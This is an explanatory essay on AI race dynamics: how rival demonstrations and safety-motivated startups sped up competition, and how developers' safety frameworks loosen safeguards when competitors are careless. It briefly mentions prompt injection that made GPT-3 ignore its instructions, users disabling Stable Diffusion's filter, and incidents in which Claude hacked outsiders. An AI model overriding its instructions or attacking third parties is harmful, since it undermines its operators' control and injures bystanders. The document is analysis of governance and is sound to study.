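Image generators spread faster than GPT-3 largely because they were cheap. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the description remains. The Munich method does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes far less computing. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and the finished model ran on a good gaming computer.

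Much of this work was already under way when DALL-E 2 appeared. The researchers behind Stable Diffusion had published their method more than three months earlier, and LAION had already collected the images. Google's paper came less than seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, too soon for Google to have started from scratch. DALL-E 2 may have brought in users and money, but it probably advanced the release of Stable Diffusion by no more than a few months.

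There is a stronger case that the first DALL-E was influential, because it inspired Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, to help start LAION. Stable Diffusion also used OpenAI's CLIP to interpret users' descriptions. But CLIP was replaceable, since Google's Imagen used a different language model that was also free to download.

The open release of Stable Diffusion undid some of the effect of OpenAI's caution. Users could easily switch off its filter, and some were soon making pornographic pictures of real people. Five weeks after the release, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. OpenAI said better safety systems had made this possible, and it had started inviting a million people in July, so the timing alone does not show that pressure from a competitor caused the decision. Google kept Imagen closed to almost everyone.

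### Does talking about a race help to start one?

People also react to what they are told a demonstration means. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that describing AI as a race is dangerous whether or not a race exists. Such talk creates mistrust and makes it harder for countries to discuss shared risks, so it may start the race it describes. A real race could then lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make armed conflict more likely. Winning would also be dangerous because it would concentrate power in the winning group. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to present AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

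In the stag hunt, a warning that a rival will never hold back can come true by lowering trust below the threshold for cooperation. Something like this seems to have happened in 2016 and 2017. Chinese readers saw the American reports as the start of a national push, and China published its plan, which then alarmed American officials and companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017. It also retells a New Yorker story that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (artificial general intelligence), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

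CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise said that the "AI arms race" story misrepresents the risks and creates new ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then, influential Americans were describing a race with China to build superintelligence, which would give the winner a lasting advantage over everyone else. He argued that there was little evidence that China was in such a race, and that believing in one might bring it about.

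The Transformer article, whose author is working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, supports him with details of Chinese policy. China's main AI programme is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project would probably require. These are good reasons to doubt that Beijing had a crash programme, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government also has reasons to keep a strategic project out of its published plans.

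Politicians can use a rival's demonstration to argue against safety rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the same day President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same to its own. The release almost certainly did not cause the revocation, since both happened on the same day, but it made the revocation easier to defend.

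### The case for showing what a model can do

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Voters and legislators are unlikely to prepare for an ability they have never seen, and outsiders cannot look for faults in a system they cannot use. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions by telling it to. This weakness, now called *prompt injection*, is still a problem for developers. Early users of DALL-E 2 reported biased pictures, and in July 2022 OpenAI changed the system so that a request such as "a firefighter" would produce a wider range of people.

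A developer can get much of this testing without a public launch. Meta let researchers apply to download OPT-175B, and Cottier estimated that hundreds or thousands of them could qualify. For the most advanced models, he favoured similarly controlled access that lets people use and study a model without receiving a copy. He also thought developers should ask whether they are really in a race to publish. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover a model like GPT-3 or the research behind it.

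Controlled access is less useful for warning the public. A few hundred testers may understand a new model very well, but they cannot get a whole country's attention. Public demonstrations that can get that attention are also the most likely to alarm competitors.

### ChatGPT

Fear of competitors helped to produce the most influential demonstration, ChatGPT. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot quickly, according to Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Some executives worried that rivals would launch one before OpenAI's next big model, GPT-4, was ready. ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff were told.

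Google learned from ChatGPT's release how many people would want to use a chatbot, as ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Google learned little about the technology, because it had already described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021. It had kept both from the public, apart from a restricted trial of LaMDA.

In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to respond. (Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself.) That month, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, was still telling staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation that outlined Google's plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept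 and create a "green lane" for faster reviews.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Baidu confirmed the same day that it was preparing a Chinese rival. On 8 February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed that an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Investors had already been marking down the company's shares because Google seemed slow.

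Google opened Bard to users in Britain and the United States on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had reviewed the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch.

This is much better evidence for the early writers' fears than the three earlier cases. Google already had the technology and had chosen to hold it back, but within weeks of a rival's success it was planning to accept more risk. The size of the effect is less certain, because another company might well have set off the same reaction within a year if OpenAI had waited. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two of LaMDA's creators, had opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, and Anthropic had one that it had not released.

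Private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, also rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Some of the money went to new competitors, and in the 2013 model, adding competitors usually increases the danger.

ChatGPT's release also made the public aware of AI's risks in a way that no research paper had. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but none of the leading developers paused. Governments did more. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where China and the United States signed the same declaration and several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

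## Founding a rival company for the sake of safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT partly out of fear of competitors. Its founders had started the company seven years earlier partly because they feared Google and did not want one company to control advanced AI. Some of their employees came to distrust OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. In 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each group may have been right to think it would be more careful than the companies already racing, but each also added a team to the race. In the 2013 model, an additional team usually makes the race more dangerous.

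### DeepMind, 2010

DeepMind only partly fits the pattern. In 2010, few people with serious money were openly trying to build general AI, so its founders had hardly any developers to distrust. But they did take the danger seriously. In an email interview posted on LessWrong in 2011, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

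Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Google's safety council met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and Musk concluded that the council was worthless. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

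### OpenAI, 2015

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he added, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The next month he outlined a plan to build the first general AI, make safety "a first-class requirement" and put five people, including himself and Musk, in charge of how to use the technology.

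The public announcement in December did not mention Google. It said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would be a nonprofit so that it would not need to make money for investors.

Within two years, the founders had the same worry about one another. They had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and Musk wanted control of any company they set up to raise it. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They pointed out that Musk feared one under Demis Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he estimated OpenAI's chance of mattering alongside Google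 at 0% unless it got billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Brockman's private notes became evidence in the case, and the court unsealed some of them in January 2026, before the trial. In 2017, he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He had also written that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. The notes show that OpenAI's leaders had personal fortunes in mind while they were deciding what kind of company it should be. This does not prove that the talk of safety was insincere, because a founder can want to be rich and still fear a dictatorship.

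### Anthropic, 2021, and Safe Superintelligence, 2024

At first, Anthropic's founders said little in public against their former employer. In May 2021 they announced $124 million in funding and described research into making large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

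The company explained its reasoning in March 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said a "maximally curious" AI would be safest, because it would find humanity interesting.

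Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then regretted it. When he, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they promised to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. This would protect their work from "short-term commercial pressures". They also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they were still joining the race.

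Each company tried to protect its purpose from the need for money, with mixed results.

| Company | Protection | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | An ethics board at Google | Its leaders failed to win legal independence |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit status | The nonprofit kept control of a profit-making company, but held only about 26% of it after October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust with no financial stake that can elect most of the board | Still in place when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 |
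| Safe Superintelligence | No products before superintelligence | Sutskever said in November 2025 that he might release something earlier |

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

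### The argument for one more company

The argument begins with the claim that advanced AI is coming no matter what any one group does. Altman said this in 2015. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. If the claim is true, a careful person who stays out of the industry leaves AI to others without preventing it.

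The claim is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, and each new company makes it a little more true. Amodei adds that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

The second step is that a careful company has to work with the most advanced models. *Core Views on AI Safety* gives two scientific reasons. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a political reason, that a company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how society handles it. These reasons were strong in 2021, when outsiders could hardly study the largest models. They weakened as companies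 gave researchers more access and others published capable models that anyone could download, although outsiders still cannot see how the leading companies train their best models.

The last step is that rivals will copy good practice, which Amodei calls a *race to the top*. Other companies can use safety methods once they are published, and public reports on risk help governments and journalists ask better questions. Competition for staff may also spread good practice. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because a few hundred researchers are so valuable that employers compete for them. But the account is Amodei's own recollection, and he has more reason than anyone to believe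 it. He also names neither the practices nor the companies.

Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Some readers think Anthropic is trying to do exactly that. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 sees a practical flaw in this plan, because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. The race to the top does not need such a pause, and Amodei thinks it works to some extent even for a company that is behind. But he admits to "a real tension", since it works best for the leader, and leading speeds up everyone else.

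### The argument against

A newcomer can be much more careful than its rivals and still make a disaster more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, the existing developers have a 20% chance of causing one. A new company has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system first, and its system would have only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows the overall risk after it joins, depending on how the others react.

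| Rivals' reaction | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| They copy its precautions | 15% | 13% |
| They do not change | 20% | 17% |
| They hurry | 25% | 20% |
| They hurry a lot | 30% | 23% |

The founders' own care therefore doesn't guarantee that their company will improve safety. Even a company that could never cause a disaster would do harm here if it raised its rivals' risk above 30%.

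A new company might make its rivals hurry by bidding for the same researchers and persuading investors to put more money into the field. It may also come close behind the leader, who then has less time to be careful. When many of the employees most worried about safety leave one developer to start another, fewer people remain at the first who will object to a risky release.

The new company's aims may also change. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes such a change at Anthropic, where he worked for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. No one had to become cynical, because if employees believe that their company is the one most likely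 to do good, almost anything that keeps it ahead looks like a contribution to safety.

If a company measures itself against its rivals, its standard falls when they behave worse. Vendrov (2026), a former Anthropic employee, says in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that the company generally seeks power as long as this does not make it look worse than Altman. He accepts that it has made serious sacrifices and that many of its employees sincerely want to do good.

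Zarkesh's most troubling point is that Anthropic has a reason to go on thinking badly of its rivals, because it justifies pushing the frontier partly by its belief that others should not lead. In the stag hunt, a company cooperates only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Founders who leave a company because they distrust its leaders start out thinking this unlikely, and to change their minds they would have to ask whether their own company was necessary. Zarkesh believes that hostility towards competitors and China has held back cooperation, although Amodei has proposed coordination with both.

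### Practices that rivals adopted

The clearest case of apparent copying is the safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first large developer to publish one, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. However, a nonprofit now called METR had helped to develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might well have published a framework within a year or so, though perhaps a vaguer one.

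Safeguards against biological weapons spread in a similar order. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it was sure that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. But a common cause explains the timing about as well as imitation does, because both companies were responding to models that had become better at biology, and OpenAI had been warning for months that its next models might be capable enough to need such protections.

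Technical methods offer better evidence, because researchers cite the work they build on. In October 2023, Anthropic published a way to break down a small model's internal activity into pieces that people could interpret, and in May 2024 it applied the method to one of its commercial models. OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 within weeks, and Google DeepMind released a large set of free tools of this kind in July. University researchers had reached the basic idea independently, but the companies' papers clearly drew on one another. This kind of research probably spread more easily because it does not require anyone to delay a product.

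Competitors have copied the most expensive safety practices least. Within hours of President Trump's order against using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War. Altman said that the agreement contained Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's example may have affected the terms, but OpenAI still took the business. There is also a small race to the bottom over biological filters. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei has said that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict filters as an argument for buying from them instead.

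Two developments in late 2026 seem more favorable to the theory. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh describes as some of the most closely guarded information in the business. He calls this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. He also notes that a speed limit based on those figures might happen to suit OpenAI.

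### Releases and money that rivals answered

OpenAI's founding set off a contest with DeepMind for staff on the day it was announced. Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to give OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk approved further increases and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that OpenAI would lose unless it hired the best people in the world. The emails give only one side's account of DeepMind's plans, but they are strong evidence that the competition affected OpenAI.

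Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried out ChatGPT because of rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic added to the pressure on OpenAI even while it was keeping Claude from the public to avoid speeding up the field. A company has no reason to hold back in response to a rival's restraint if it cannot see that restraint or does not expect it to last. The rumour was one influence among several, however, and OpenAI also had GPT-4 almost ready.

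Anthropic was at first reluctant to advance the frontier, but later it more often released new kinds of systems before its rivals. It showed a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI released a comparable system in January 2025. It introduced Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software on its own, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. All three companies had been working on such systems for some time, so Anthropic probably sped up its rivals' releases by months at most.

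Anthropic has also attracted a great deal of money. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion. Both competed in cloud computing with Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had raised this way, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Without Anthropic, some of this money would have gone to other AI developers, but it is hard to believe that all of it would have.

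### Calvin and Amodei, October 2026

By then, critics who shared Anthropic's fears had begun to doubt its record. In October 2026, a draft AI safety bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. The bill would have overridden parts of state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs wrote a post defending the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered the post point by point. The company said it wanted the government to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought a dangerous model should be taken down before the case is argued.

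Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was still not engaging with the heart of the matter. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Besides its spending on computing power and automated AI research, they included the following:

- It had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that risks were under control.
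- It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that letter.
- It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February, but until June it shared them only with a few partners who defend computer systems against cyberattacks. It released them generally once it had better safeguards against their use in such attacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", he wrote. He also listed Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, a California law on AI safety, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

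According to Mowshowitz, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill better. He defended the weaker commitments as necessary flexibility and said the spending was ordinary business that predated his call to slow down.

The two lists are largely compatible. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage to take precautions, and his best example is the four-month delay of Mythos, a long time in this industry. Calvin's shows that the company keeps its freedom to race when giving it up would mean falling behind. The remark about second place bluntly restates the second step in the argument for founding Anthropic, so Calvin's main disagreement is with that argument. Amodei said much the same when he wrote that many of the criticisms followed from a strategy the company had held for years.

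### The critics' statement, November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its safety branding to win over investors, staff and the public, and has quietly weakened its pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Geoffrey Irving, whose team at OpenAI had applied human feedback to language models.

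The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out the charges in more detail. Its best evidence comes from a filing for investors in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that progress due to AI may soon reach a level the company's policy treats as dramatic. A weaker piece of evidence is a leaked 2023 pitch to investors about a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which the institute quotes as a sign that Anthropic was working towards self-improving AI all along. TechCrunch, which reported the leak, took the phrase to refer to a known training method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles.

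The institute also complains that Anthropic would not back a 2024 California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI opposed even the weakened bill, which the governor then vetoed. Anthropic looks worse when compared with its own warnings than with its rivals.

The signatories would not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include both people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it slowed. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, asked the company to stop its work on self-improving AI and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely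 than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

That is the hardest criticism for Anthropic to answer, because it accepts the company's own account of the race. Amodei can reply that he has called for a slower pace and for laws to enforce it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei made this call while Anthropic was winning, when a slowdown by everyone would have preserved its lead. Amodei's decision in November to delay Anthropic's next training run is less open to this objection, because it did not depend on anyone else stopping.

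Anthropic's best defence is that its withdrawal would not end the race. If it had closed in 2026, OpenAI and Google would have remained, with less competition and without Anthropic's example to follow. Its customers, computing power and many of its staff would probably have gone to them. The case for keeping an existing careful company is therefore stronger than the case for founding one, and Anthropic's defenders sometimes answer doubts about whether it should have been founded with reasons for keeping it open.

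### What would have happened otherwise

Judging the founding of Anthropic would require knowing what its founders would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI. They might have slowed OpenAI down, or they might have lost every argument. Later events point towards the second. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But OpenAI had already lost Anthropic's founders, a group of senior people who might have taken Leike's side.

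The evidence about rivals has the same problem, because nobody can observe when OpenAI would have published a safety framework or released a chatbot without Anthropic. Cottier's estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up other developers was uncertain by a factor of 18, even though he was studying one model and could interview people who had built its successors. An estimate for a whole company would also have to weigh a slightly earlier ChatGPT against slightly better safeguards on every later model, and nobody has a common unit for comparing them.

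In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have undone the split and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Sutskever, then a board member, testified in October 2025 that he had opposed the idea and that it had failed because of practical obstacles. A merger would have removed a competitor, as Armstrong and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier. It would also have put most of the field's leading researchers under one management, which OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent.

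## Clauses that loosen safeguards when a rival is careless

When Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, it could not know whether its rivals would adopt similar rules. A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model may lose customers to one that hasn't, and the public then faces the danger anyway. Several developers have therefore written exceptions into their frameworks. These are *competitor-dependent clauses*, whose force depends on what other developers do. Most of those published between 2023 and 2025 let a company weaken its safeguards, or count a model as less dangerous, because of what competitors had released.

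### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a developer lists abilities that could make a model dangerous, sets thresholds for them and tests its new models. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add certain safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before continuing to build it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out what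 those should be, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's management decides.

These precautions can be expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Halting development could be far more expensive. In the stag hunt, a company that takes such precautions alone gets b, the lowest payoff in the example. A competitor-dependent clause lets it avoid that payoff by loosening its safeguards when a rival is careless.

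### Anthropic's exception grows

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced these clauses through the frameworks of six companies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The brief includes the wording of each framework as of October 2025.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a very narrow exception under which the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments.

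In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a much wider exception. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger itself, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the American government for regulation.

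The reason for the exception had also changed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions to help prevent a catastrophe, while the 2024 version let it do so simply because keeping them would achieve little. Anthropic would also lobby governments afterwards instead of consulting them beforehand. It set no minimum level for its safeguards, and it could act on a forecast, since a rival needed only to be "on track" to pass a threshold. Anthropic kept the clause in a May 2025 revision.

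### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, for cases where another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without "comparable" safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area, on four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
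- It must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI said it included the last condition because it feared "a race to the bottom on safety". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, listed the clause under "responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success, whereas the new clause dealt with a careless one.

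Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That goes a little further than OpenAI's wording, which is about lowering safeguards. But OpenAI would withhold such a model because its safeguards were inadequate, so lowering the safeguard requirement could have the effect Fortune described.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the four conditions. In the ordinary review before a release, OpenAI's safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This baseline covers other companies' models that have passed the thresholds, along with those models' safeguards. OpenAI did not promise to announce when a competitor's carelessness had changed that judgment.

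### Four companies with looser wording

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, made no such comparison with competitors. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This nearly made the whole framework conditional on what others did, and Google DeepMind removed the line that September. It kept a narrower provision on protecting a model's weights from theft, which lets the company lower the recommended level of security if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

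The argument for that exception is fairly strong, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow this comparison for security, but it is less clear whether the code does so for other safeguards.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published their first framework in February 2025. Their provisions apply earlier, when the company decides how dangerous a model is. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Existing tools might include other companies' models, though Amazon did not mention them.

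Meta's test is the most demanding. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that could each guide an amateur through building the same weapon. If one model disappeared, the amateur could use the other, so this test, read literally, would put both below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

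A provision of this kind can have the same effect as OpenAI's clause with less publicity. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a safeguard, but a company that decides its model adds little to what is already available may never have to apply the safeguard.

### The versions in force by late 2026

| Developer | What triggers or shapes the exception | Date of wording | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
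| Anthropic | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | October 2024 | Rewritten in 2026 |
| OpenAI | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 | Apparently still in force in September 2026, with a revision under way |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security | September 2025 | Update in April 2026 |
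| Meta | The catastrophe would be possible without Meta's model | February 2025 | Fuller framework by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Existing tools and downloadable models already provide much of the same ability | February 2025 | In force in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Existing research and tools already provide much of the same help | February 2025 | In force in October 2025 |

The older wording may be out of date for some of these companies. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's September version, and the company updated their post on 17 April 2026.

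OpenAI's position is more complicated because the company now has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of Californian and European law. That framework has no clause that depends on what competitors do. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause in that older framework remained in place.

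The omission matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it has published under the state's law. In its framework under that law, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It would have to meet that standard even if it used the clause in its other framework, although it kept considerable discretion to decide what is acceptable.

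In August 2026, OpenAI announced it would revise its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post about its upcoming model Astra, still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Why the companies find this reasonable

The clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk, the total amount, is hard to estimate for catastrophes that are rare or have never happened. Comparing two situations is easier. For example, a test can compare how far people get in planning an attack with and without a model.

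OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a competitor cannot make OpenAI's model look safer by releasing a dangerous one. Microsoft's baseline is what is "currently available", which changes with every release.

In other industries, comparisons with competitors usually raise safety standards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they found is in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are under strict official oversight.

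The argument for matching a careless rival can still be sound. Suppose 100 people try to misuse AI to build a weapon, all of them use the rival's unguarded model, and ten succeed. Another company's safeguards would prevent none of those successes, so that company would be spending money and annoying legitimate customers without making anyone safer.

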